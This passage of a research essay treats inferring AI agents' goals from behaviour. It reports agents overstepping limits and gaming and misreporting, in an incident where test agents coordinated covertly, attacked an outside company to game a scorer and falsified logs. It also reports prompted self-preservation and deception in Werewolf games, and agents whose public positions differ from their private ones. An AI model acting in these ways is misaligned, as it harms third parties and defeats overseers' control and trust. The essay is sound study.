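$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s') \ \ge\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}(s') \qquad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

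Here $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected return from $s'$ under the policy $\pi$. The action the agent takes must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

Suppose a robot is either at a loading dock or at its charger, and at each step it can stay or move to the other place. We see it leave the charger for the dock and then stay there. If the rewards for being at the dock and the charger are $r_D$ and $r_C$, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the dock has a value of $10\,r_D$ and the charger a value of $r_C + 9\,r_D$. The condition then reduces to $r_D \ge r_C$. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, −5 and −6, and 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

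Watching the robot in other surroundings can rule out some candidate objectives. Suppose one robot earns 1 at the dock and 0 anywhere else, while another earns −1 at the charger and 0 anywhere else. They act alike in the original surroundings, but if we add a storeroom, the first still goes to the dock, while the second may go to either the dock or the storeroom because it earns 0 at both.

Other differences never show up in behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell described an important family of them in 1999, called potential-based shaping. We choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state and change the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ to

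$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, each $\Phi$ cancels except the one for the starting state. The total for every path from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. For example, suppose the robot earns 1 for each step that ends at the dock and 0 for each step that ends at the charger, and $\Phi$ is 0 at the dock and 10 at the charger.

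| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock to dock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dock to charger | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Charger to charger | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Charger to dock | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Under the new reward, a robot that goes from the dock to the charger and stays there earns 9 once and then −1 at every later step, for a return of 0. A robot that stays at the dock has a return of 10. Both returns are the same as under the original reward. An analyst who recovered the new reward would predict the robot's behaviour correctly but could easily misdescribe its goal as reaching the charger.

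### Wanting and planning

So far we have assumed that the agent plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy, so that $\pi = p(R)$. The analyst sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both parts. The robot that always heads for the dock might

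- want to be at the dock and plan well;
- want to be at the charger and always choose the worst action for that purpose;
- want nothing and follow a fixed routine.

For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. More observation doesn't help identify the reward, since this holds even when the analyst knows the policy perfectly. For example, a robot that maximises a reward behaves identically in every environment to one that minimises the negative of that reward.

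Preferring the simplest explanation of a team's behaviour is not enough to identify its objective. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward. Any such program can also produce the policy by running the planner on the reward, and a few more instructions turn that policy into a fixed routine with a reward of zero. The fixed routine is therefore always among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite either.

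A realistic description of a person is probably much longer. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a realistic description.

They also acknowledge that a program's length depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to make the realistic description the shortest. Their results apply to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

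They propose adding "normative assumptions", which state in advance what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a likely goal. They point out that people often agree about what others want, so people must share such assumptions. If we assume that the robot chooses the better move more often than the worse one, we can rule out that it wants the charger. A common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. This allows for random mistakes, but it gives wrong answers if the agent makes the same mistake repeatedly. Other researchers have estimated particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the agent's preferences.

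The argument is weaker for artificial agents, because their engineers have more evidence than behaviour alone. They know the learning rule, can read the stored estimates, and can change one input and retrain the agent.

### Tests for groups

To infer a team's objective, we also have to ask how the team weighs its members' interests. Suppose two robots share a budget for battery charge and radio time. In the first period, charge costs 2 a unit and radio time costs 1, and the robots buy 4 units of charge and 1 of radio time. In the second, the prices are reversed, and they buy 1 unit of charge and 4 of radio time. They spend 9 each time, although the other period's purchase would have cost only 6. A single buyer with fixed tastes who always preferred more to less wouldn't do this, because each purchase would have to be better than the other.

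Two buyers could have made these purchases. If robot 1 uses only charge and robot 2 uses only radio time, the purchases fit a team that gave more weight to robot 1 in the first period and to robot 2 in the second. Economists call this the collective model and use it to study how households spend money.

Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022), in *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, applied a test of this model that Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen had published in 2011. A group passes if some set of weights $\mu_t^i$ and utility functions $U^i$ satisfies

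$$\sum_i \mu^i_t\, U^i(\beta^i_t) \ \ge\ \sum_i \mu^i_t\, U^i(\zeta^i)$$

in every period $t$, where $\beta^i_t$ is what member $i$ received and the $\zeta^i$ are any other shares that the group could have bought for the same money. The weights may change from period to period.

The analyst needs the prices, the group's total purchases and at least a partial record of who received what. The theorem behind the test states that the data fit the model exactly when the totals can be divided into shares $q^i_t$, consistent with that record, for which there are positive numbers $u^i_t$ and $\lambda^i_t$ with

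$$u^i_s - u^i_t \ \le\ \lambda^i_t\, \alpha_t \cdot (q^i_s - q^i_t)$$

for every member and every pair of periods, where $\alpha_t$ is the list of prices. The number $u^i_t$ measures how well off member $i$ was in period $t$. If another period's share would have cost no more at that period's prices, the member can't have preferred it.

Knowing what each robot received can change the result of the test. If the analyst knew that robot 1 had received everything in both periods, the purchases would fail, because robot 1 would then be a single inconsistent buyer.

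In Snow and colleagues' application, an aircraft or other target tests whether the radars tracking it are coordinating. The target's manoeuvres act as prices because they change how the radars can best use their limited power. The target measures the radars' total output and part of each radar's individual output. In a simulation, three radars that maximised a weighted sum of their utilities over ten steps passed the test. Of 100 datasets generated with random output for each radar, five also passed.

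A pass is weaker evidence of coordination when coordination is rare. If one network in 100 coordinates, and 5 per cent of the others pass by chance, only about 17 per cent of the networks that pass are coordinating.

A more serious limitation, which follows from the theorem itself, is that radars acting selfishly can also pass the test. The 100 datasets did not cover this case, because their radars behaved randomly. If each radar has its own power budget and maximises its own utility at the same prices as the others, each one satisfies the inequalities. The group then passes even if its members have never exchanged a message. The analyst can choose weights that make the resulting division look like a joint decision.

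Passing the test also doesn't show that the group gives its members the equal weight that the team-average objective requires, because a team that gave all its weight to one member would pass. This version of the test assumes that each member's utility depends only on its own share, so it doesn't suit robots that can collide.

### A wrong estimate or a different goal

In the warehouse example, an analyst might see robots 1 and 2 follow plan B, which gives priority to robot 3. If the analyst assumed that the two robots planned well, the analyst would conclude that they were maximising robot 3's reward, so the revealed objective is $J^-$.

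Yet both robots are trying to raise the team average. They estimate it at 5 per step for plan B and 2 for plan A, when the true figures are 3 and 4. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the same policy fits both robot 3's reward paired with accurate estimates and the team average paired with wrong ones.

Engineers' response should depend on whether the robots are mistaken or are seeking robot 3's reward. Accurate information would correct the robots' behaviour if they were mistaken, but otherwise it could only help them pursue that reward more effectively.

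Engineers can separate the explanations by changing what the robots learn from.

| Intervention | If robots 1 and 2 seek the team average but misjudge it | If robots 1 and 2 seek robot 3's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the true average reward and resume training | They switch to plan A | They keep to plan B |
| Silence robot 3 and retrain | They switch to plan A | They keep to plan B, if they can still tell what robot 3 receives |
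| Compare estimated and measured team reward under plan B | Estimate 5, measured 3 | Estimate 3, measured 3 |

Engineers supply the true rewards by replacing the shared estimate $\bar r$ with the actual average. They also retrain the value estimates, which would otherwise continue to forecast robot 3's return. They must leave the rest of the learning rule alone. If they replaced the reward that a self-interested robot maximises, they would give it a new goal, and they could not infer the old one from its change in behaviour. The robots also have to resume learning and try both plans, because more accurate estimates don't change a policy that has stopped learning.

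Silencing one member at a time shows how much each member's messages affect the team. With robot 3 silenced, robots 1 and 2 average only with each other and estimate plan A's reward at 5. If robot 3 averages as agreed, its messages lower this estimate to 4, a third of the way to its own reward of 2. If it refuses to average, its messages lower the estimate to 2. In a team of $N$ members with equal weights, an honest member can move the estimate only $1/N$ of the way to its own reward, so a larger shift shows that the member has too much influence.

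Silencing an honest dissenter can reverse the team's decision, so a change of plan alone doesn't show that a member is dishonest. An unchanged plan also doesn't show that the others share robot 3's goal, because a silenced robot can still block the aisle.

The filtering experiments by Figura, Lin and colleagues come close to this test, because trimming determined whether cooperative agents served a greedy teammate or their own team. We would expect this result if wrong estimates caused the agents' behaviour.

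Comparing estimated with measured reward requires no retraining, but it needs a record of rewards that the adversary can't edit. The comparison can also point to the source of the error. Under plan B, the shared estimate of 5 matches robot 3's reward, while robots 1 and 2 each receive 2, which suggests that robot 3 is the source. Engineers should also run plan A for a few episodes, since the robots rejected it partly because they misestimated its reward. A gap between estimated and measured reward shows that the estimate is wrong, but not that anyone misled the team, because features that describe the situation poorly can also cause one.

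### Agreement among the members

Finding that all the members estimate the team's reward alike doesn't help us tell whether the team has an adversary. The consensus step makes the estimates agree whether they are right or wrong, as it did in the simulation by Figura and colleagues, so agreement is about equally likely with and without an adversary.

Agreement is strong evidence only when the estimates are independent. Suppose five sensors each give a yes-or-no reading that is correct 80% of the time. Five independent yes readings raise the odds in favour of yes by a factor of $4^5$, or 1,024. If four of the sensors copy the fifth, five yes readings raise the odds by a factor of only 4. Members of a networked team copy from one another at every step, so their estimates are far from independent.

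Agreement about the estimate would not identify the goal either. Two robots can agree that plan A has the higher team average while one of them prefers plan B for its own benefit. Disagreement that persists late in training is more informative, because it suggests a broken link or two members that both refuse to average.

### What language models say they value and what they choose

Unlike a grid agent, a language model can describe its values in words. Researchers have compared these descriptions, which they call stated preferences, with the model's choices, which they call revealed preferences. Stated preferences come from the model itself, so they differ from a team's stated objective, which its designers wrote. Most of this research has so far tested one model at a time.

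In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete versions. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether an autonomous car should swerve to do so. They measured how often a model favoured a principle across ten wordings of the general question, and how often it followed that principle in the concrete versions. The two frequencies differed by 37 percentage points on average for GPT-4.1 and by 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

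Some differences of this kind are not contradictions. In one version, the car would hit two people to save five, and somebody who accepts sacrificing one life may reasonably refuse to sacrifice two. Another general question is about other people's preferences, namely whether they put looks before money when they choose a partner.

The format of the question also affects the size of the gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models' rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with rankings inferred from their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The match improved when models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions but not in the dilemmas. For one Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 (1 is a perfect match). When models could also answer this way in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and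 the correlation fell to around zero or below. Forcing a choice can therefore make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. Instructing models to follow their own stated ranking didn't reliably make their choices match it.

The dilemmas came from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), which found that the values revealed by models' choices could predict risky behaviour, including on a separate test of harmful behaviour. A model's choices may therefore be informative even when its description of its values is not.

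In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether 12 models could predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, counting versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the model to predict that rate for each subject area. They then compared its predictions with several alternatives.

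| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given only a description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

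The models seem to have known something about how AI systems behave, but little about how their own behaviour differed from that of other systems. Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general mainly made the answers more flattering. In the evaluations that measured harmful behaviour, models given a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The most advanced models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, though the data could not rule out a small one.

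Two other studies also found weak links between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire 30 times and had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The correlation between the questionnaire and the ratings averaged 0.09, though it was 0.40 for verbosity. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.3 between language models' questionnaire answers and their choices in scenarios. The correlation for people was only 0.4, so people also show a gap between their answers and their choices.

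### Whether the choices are stable enough to reveal preferences

All these comparisons assume that a model's choices reflect preferences that persist when the wording changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged this assumption in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five leading models survey questions on social and political opinions, and changed only the order of the answer scale or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the same survey.

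The opposing case comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), which asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. As models grew larger, a single utility function predicted their choices more accurately, and they produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Khan and colleagues report that some of the paper's main findings didn't hold when a model could say it was indifferent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that, across seven newer models, utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted an average of 94 per cent of its other choices. The answers were therefore consistent within one format, but the paper also describes a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

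High accuracy of this kind can coexist with real inconsistency, because most pairs in a long list are easy to rank. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for patterns that random errors around one ranking couldn't produce. With only such errors, a model that chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time should choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. All seven open-weight models they tested broke this rule more than chance would allow, even with the wording and order fixed. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

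Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. This resembles the case of the two robots, whose purchases made no sense as the choices of a single buyer but fitted a pair with changing weights. On the car dilemmas, it took only one ranking to fit one model's choices and almost five to fit another's, compared with two or three for the human data. A user who sees one answer may therefore see a preference that doesn't appear in the model's average ranking.

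Some of the judgements models make about other people's preferences are also unstable. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked for that person's preferences in dollars. If the person would pay 300 dollars for one flight and 250 for another, a 50-dollar discount on the second should make them equally attractive. The models' answers often failed such checks by large amounts. However, Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that nine open-weight models' preferences about flights, restaurants and products stayed fairly stable when the wording or order changed, although the models disagreed considerably with one another. Instability therefore seems to depend on the model and the question.

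Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains even when choices are stable, because a model may choose badly by its own standards. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by estimating preferences and decision errors together. The researchers fitted both to the models' answers to questions, then used them to predict choices in the last round of several games, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions still differed from what the models did, most consistently in how much money they won for themselves. Poor planning for future rounds can't explain that difference, but it could arise if the models' preferences changed between the questions and the games, or if they made errors that the fitted model doesn't include.

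## Do teams of language-model agents depart from their stated goals?

Teams of language-model agents often fail to do what their designers asked, but there is little evidence that the cause is a goal they learned in training. In the most detailed experiment on the question, the researchers wrote a different goal into one agent's instructions. Studies of failed runs mostly point to unclear roles and poor communication. The closest case to a learned goal occurred in July 2026, when about 700 agents that were supposed to be taking a security test attacked an outside company.

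Unlike the agents on the grid, each language-model agent gets its stated goal from a prompt written by a designer. Its network usually stays fixed while it works, and any training happened earlier, often on other tasks. If such an agent pursues an unexpected goal, the cause may lie in its instructions, its conversation with other agents or its training.

### A Werewolf player with a different goal

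Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, used Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, to study how one member's goal affects its team. The eight players are divided into two Werewolves and a Village side of four Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night the Werewolves choose a player to eliminate, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor protects one player. Each day the survivors debate and then vote in secret, and a player who gets more than half the votes leaves the game. The Village wins when both Werewolves are out, and the Werewolves win when they are as numerous as the remaining Village players.

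In the normal games, every player tried to win for its own side. In the other games, one player kept its role and abilities, but its prompt gave it a different goal. A self-preserving player tried to stay alive whichever side won, and a hostile player tried to make its own side lose. The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of role, goal and model, using Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini. They made sure the player with the changed goal survived the first night.

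The Village won 70.75 per cent of the normal games on average. When one Village member was self-preserving, the Village's win rate fell by an average of 13.75 percentage points across the three roles and four models, and by 37 points in the worst case. A hostile member lowered it more, and a hostile Seer lowered it the most, by up to 57 points.

For every model, the Doctor was the self-preserving member that harmed the Village most. The table shows how often the Doctor used its protection on itself.

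| Doctor's goal | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-5 mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village victory | 5.7% | 15.3% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Self-preservation | 38.0% | 70.3% | 23.7% | 33.3% |
| Village defeat | 17.1% | 59.7% | 16.2% | 21.0% |

A Doctor that protects itself leaves the Seer exposed, so the Village may lose its best source of information. Yet self-preserving Village players were not significantly more likely to survive. Fauchard and colleagues suggest that the others may suspect such a player of being a Werewolf if it stays silent, while speaking up attracts the real Werewolves' attention.

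The hostile Seers' reasoning shows that they did so much harm by first reporting genuine findings to build trust, then using that trust to cast suspicion on innocent Villagers. The assembly robot's partner that delivered ten parts before it stopped exploited trust in the same way.

A member whose goal differs from its team's doesn't always hurt the team. A Werewolf can survive to the end only if the Werewolves win, so protecting itself mostly helps its side too. Against a pair that included a self-preserving Werewolf, the Village won 40 per cent of its games with Gemma and 33 per cent with Qwen, significantly less than against a normal pair.

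### Why most of the self-preservation effects may be chance

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. The differences were significant for all 12 combinations of model and Village role when the player was hostile, but for only one of the 12 when the player was self-preserving.

The main reason is the small number of games. With 30 games per setting and a normal win rate of about 70 per cent, the Village has to win about nine fewer games for the difference to be significant. That is a fall of 30 percentage points, more than twice the average effect. With Llama, for example, the Village won 20 of 30 games with a normal Doctor and 12 of 30 with a self-preserving one, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall of 14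 points would have required roughly 200 games per setting.

The single significant result is weak evidence by itself. Even if self-preservation had no effect, 12 independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 46 per cent of the time.

The results are more convincing when the 12 settings are taken together, because they contain 360 games with a self-preserving player on the Village side. Fauchard and colleagues counted some normal games towards several roles, so there were fewer separate normal games. Even if there were only 30 for each model, the average fall would be nearly three times its standard error. Self-preserving members therefore probably harm the Village in general, but the experiment can't show how much harm one does in a particular role with a particular model.

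### What the other players could notice

Before each public statement, the agents wrote private reasoning. Fauchard and colleagues converted these texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then used a program to sort them into three groups by similarity. The groups closely matched the three goals, except that normal and self-preserving Werewolves were hard to tell apart. When the researchers compared the public statements in the same way, those made under different goals overlapped heavily.

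The agents' reasoning may separate into groups partly because of the prompts. One self-preserving Villager began by writing "My sole objective is survival", and a program could group such texts correctly just by detecting restated instructions. The private actions are better evidence that the agents' strategies changed. Hostile players voted very differently from normal ones, and Doctors protected themselves more often.

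The other players voted against a player with a changed goal about as often as they would have otherwise. Twice a day, the researchers asked each of them whether anyone was pursuing a goal that didn't belong to its role. More than 90 per cent of the time, they answered that nobody was, although the question explained what to look for.

Public speech changed slightly. A normal Seer revealed its role or findings in 53 per cent of its statements, and a self-preserving Seer did so in 37 per cent. This difference is clear over hundreds of games, but nobody could identify a Seer's goal from five statements, in which a normal Seer would reveal such information two or three times and a self-preserving one about twice. A designer who can inspect the secret votes and the Doctor's choices has much better evidence than the players do.

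These experiments show what happens to a team when one member has a different goal, but not how a model might acquire such a goal. The goals came from prompts, and no agent learned anything during the games. The self-preserving Doctor followed its instructions, whereas Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent learned through training to send misleading messages.

### Positions that change with the audience

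An agent may also misreport its view when nobody has explicitly given it a reason to. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had pairs of agents discuss whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a research paper. One agent in each pair had something to lose by disagreeing with the other. The prompts didn't tell the agents to persuade each other, agree or maximise any reward.

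At each of its five turns, an agent stated its position once in private, after a promise that the other agent would never see the answer, and once in public. Only the public answer entered the conversation. Both answers followed the same instructions and history, so the researchers could attribute differences between them to the audience.

They ran each scenario with no added background, with background that supported the first agent's own role, and with background that gave it a reason to agree with its partner, such as a debt to a sponsor or a future funding decision. With ten models and five repeats, this made 750 runs. The first agent's public and private positions differed 2.8 per cent of the time without added background and 39.9 per cent of the time when it had a reason to agree. Background that supported its role lowered the figure to 0.5 per cent, so extra text alone didn't cause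 the increase.

In one promotion case, the agent wrote, off the record, that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence". It added that the evidence for promotion was still insufficient.

Individual models varied widely around the 40 per cent average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's positions differed in about 91 per cent of turns when it had a reason to agree, and Claude Opus 4.6's in about 9 per cent. The published standard error of 1.3 points assumes that all 1,500 turns are independent, but turns in the same conversation resemble one another. If we treat each model's average as one observation, the standard error is about 10 points. The effect is still clear, but the average is a poor guide to what an untested model would do.

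Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues call the pattern "latent objective emergence", meaning that a social aim nobody stated comes to shape the agent's output. They don't claim that the off-the-record answer is the agent's real belief. A promise of confidentiality and a description of a powerful sponsor may lead a model to write what a person in that story would say. Earlier studies of stated and revealed preferences compared a model's descriptions of its values with its choices, but here both answers are statements, and neither has consequences outside the conversation.

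The difference still matters to a team because the other members see only an agent's public answer. Suppose three agents review a design and two privately oppose it, but one of those two depends on the agent that supports the design. If the dependent agent publicly votes with that supporter, the design passes two to one. Every member would have counted the votes correctly, and a filter for extreme reports would find nothing to remove.

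### Two agents with different targets

Two agents that openly pull a shared answer in different directions may satisfy neither designer. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, worked out how far each ends up from its goal in a simple case. Their agents are small versions of the networks behind language models. Each has a target, which is a list of numbers that best fits the data in its prompt. The agents take turns to revise a shared answer, and each moves it a small step towards its own target:

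$$\text{W's turn:}\quad x \leftarrow x + \eta\, S_W (w^{*} - x), \qquad \text{U's turn:}\quad x \leftarrow x + \eta\, S_U (u^{*} - x)$$

Agent W's target is $w^*$ and agent U's is $u^*$. The shared answer is $x$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The matrices $S_W$ and $S_U$ depend on the data in the two prompts and determine how strongly each agent pulls in each direction.

When the steps are very small, the answer $x$ stops moving once the two pulls cancel:

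$$S_W (x - w^{*}) + S_U (x - u^{*}) = 0$$

The agents therefore settle on a weighted average of their targets. Writing $\Delta = u^* - w^*$ for the gap between the targets and $S = S_W + S_U$ for the combined pull, we get agent U's squared error:

$$\lVert x - u^{*} \rVert^2 = \Delta^{\top} S_W\, S^{-2} S_W\, \Delta$$

Agent W's error has the same form, with $S_U$ in place of $S_W$, so each agent's error depends on the gap between the targets and on how strongly the other agent pulls.

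For example, suppose W's target is (1, 0) and U's is (0, 1), at right angles to each other. If both agents pull equally in every direction, they settle at (0.5, 0.5), about 0.71 from each target. For any two targets of length 1 separated by an angle $\theta$, equal pulls leave each agent at a distance of $\sin(\theta/2)$ from its target. This distance is 0 when the targets coincide, 0.5 when they are 60 degrees apart, and 1 when they point in opposite directions.

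If W's data make it pull three times as strongly as U does, the agents settle at (0.75, 0.25). W is then about 0.35 from its target, and U is about 1.06 from its own. As in the honest team with unequal communication weights, the shared answer serves a combination of goals that neither agent was told to pursue.

Cosentino and colleagues prove that upper and lower bounds on the error never fall as the angle grows, and in 1,000 simulated pairs the error tended to rise. But one agent's error can fall when the agents pull more strongly in some directions than in others, because a wider angle can then put more of the disagreement where that agent meets little resistance.

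The analysis also covers an agent that knows its partner's target and data. This agent can choose its own data so that it reaches its target exactly and leaves the partner with a lasting error. A helpful agent with similar information can bring the shared answer straight to the partner's target by changing its own target at every turn to correct the partner's latest error.

Cosentino and colleagues confirmed the attack with GPT-5 mini, but their prompt gave the model the formula for the direction of each step and asked it to do the calculation. The results mainly show that the model can do this arithmetic. They don't show how language models behave when they disagree about a plan. The researchers limit their conclusions to this setting and offer them as hypotheses to test on more realistic teams.

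### How often teams fail through poor specification or coordination

The failures described so far came from goals or pressures that researchers had built into the prompts. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied teams of language-model agents that were all supposed to be working on the same task. They sorted the failures they found in records of the teams' work into 14 types, which they called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy.

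*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an early version of the study covered 150 tasks and five frameworks, which are software packages for building such teams. The dataset has since grown to 1,642 records from seven frameworks, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model assigned the labels. People also labelled some of the records, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives their agreement as 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

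The 14 types fall into three categories. *Beyond the Leaderboard* and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) give slightly different shares for them.

| Category | Examples | *Beyond the Leaderboard* | *Think Locally, Explain Globally* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Unclear roles, no rule for when to stop | about 42% | 44.2% |
| Coordination between agents | Conflicting assumptions, information not passed on | about 37% | 32.3% |
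| Checking the result | Accepting a wrong answer, stopping too early | about 21% | 23.5% |

In both sets of figures, the first two categories account for more than three-quarters of failures. The percentages are shares of failures, not of all runs, so they don't measure how often a team fails.

Badly stated goals account for only part of the first category, which makes up over 40 per cent of failures. The category also includes agents that ignored clear instructions, which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* puts at 11.8 per cent of all failures. Another 7.4 per cent, in the coordination category, were cases of "task derailment", in which an agent drifted from its assigned task. These two types most resemble a departure from the stated goal, and together they make up about a fifth of all failures.

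Even these cases rarely reveal another goal. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring teams of agents, counts withholding important information as a coordination failure. A self-interested agent might withhold information deliberately, but an agent that had lost track of the conversation would leave the same gap in the record. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns against treating an automatic label as a definitive explanation, because several causes often interact.

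Some ways of organising agents seem to make particular failures more likely. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared arrangements of agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, agents that criticised one another's answers abandoned a minority view that was correct. In another, agents worked in sequence, and later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. The first failure resembles what happens when trimming discards an honest dissenter's report, although here nobody had told the agents to discard unusual reports.

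*ToMAS* (2026) reports that written roles and procedures reduce design failures, but that coordination failures persist. Agents may exchange all the necessary messages and still fail to combine what each knows. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues predicted that better models alone would not remove the failures. They based that prediction on 2025 models, so it needs retesting on the much stronger models released since.

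### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account in August as *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, the research organisation METR released a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its staff prepared with a researcher from Redwood Research.

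The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills. Each task gave an agent software with a known weakness, which it had to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. Agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

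Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Agents working on these tasks rarely gave up. Instead, some began to look for ways to cheat, and in the process found a way to leave messages for one another. Of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages, 93 per cent were among the unsolved 198.

METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the participants were a small minority, but we don't know how many of the others would have joined if they had found the board.

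According to METR, the agents' main aim in attacking Hugging Face seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find details of the scorer in Hugging Face's data.

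Their belief was wrong because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack could not improve their scores.

OpenAI differs from METR in emphasis, describing attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause of the incident. The two accounts partly overlap, since OpenAI also reports that agents spent much effort reasoning about the scorer. METR's account fits the impossible tasks better, because many agents were already confident that no legitimate solution existed.

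METR based its judgement on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and on six days its team spent at OpenAI. The team had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records, and the team could not rule out that it had missed other falsifications.

### Several goals could explain the attack

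The attack clearly departed from the stated objective. Agents recognised in their own reasoning that it was outside their task, so misunderstanding the instructions can't fully explain the attack. It is harder to determine which objective they were pursuing instead.

If the agents had wanted only to retrieve the flags, most of them could have stopped early. They continued, which suggests they were trying to satisfy the scorer, or what they believed the scorer to be. If so, the attack resulted from a wrong estimate together with a goal the designers hadn't intended. Correcting the estimate would have removed the reason for this attack, but the agents might still have cheated by submitting flags they hadn't earned.

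A second explanation is that agents adopted goals from one another. Some risked making their own tasks unsolvable by running experiments to get results that might help the group. This was sometimes less of a sacrifice than it appears, because some of these agents had already seen a flag and, under the group's mistaken theory, could no longer earn a valid score. Other agents recruited them partly by pointing this out. But helping wouldn't improve their own scores either, so concern for those scores can't fully explain why they agreed.

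Requests from other agents also seem to have weakened agents' restraint. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after noting that its instructions didn't cover an outside company. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. But not every agent complied. One considered the activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to a passage of METR's report that a reader quoted in the comments on the report's LessWrong version.

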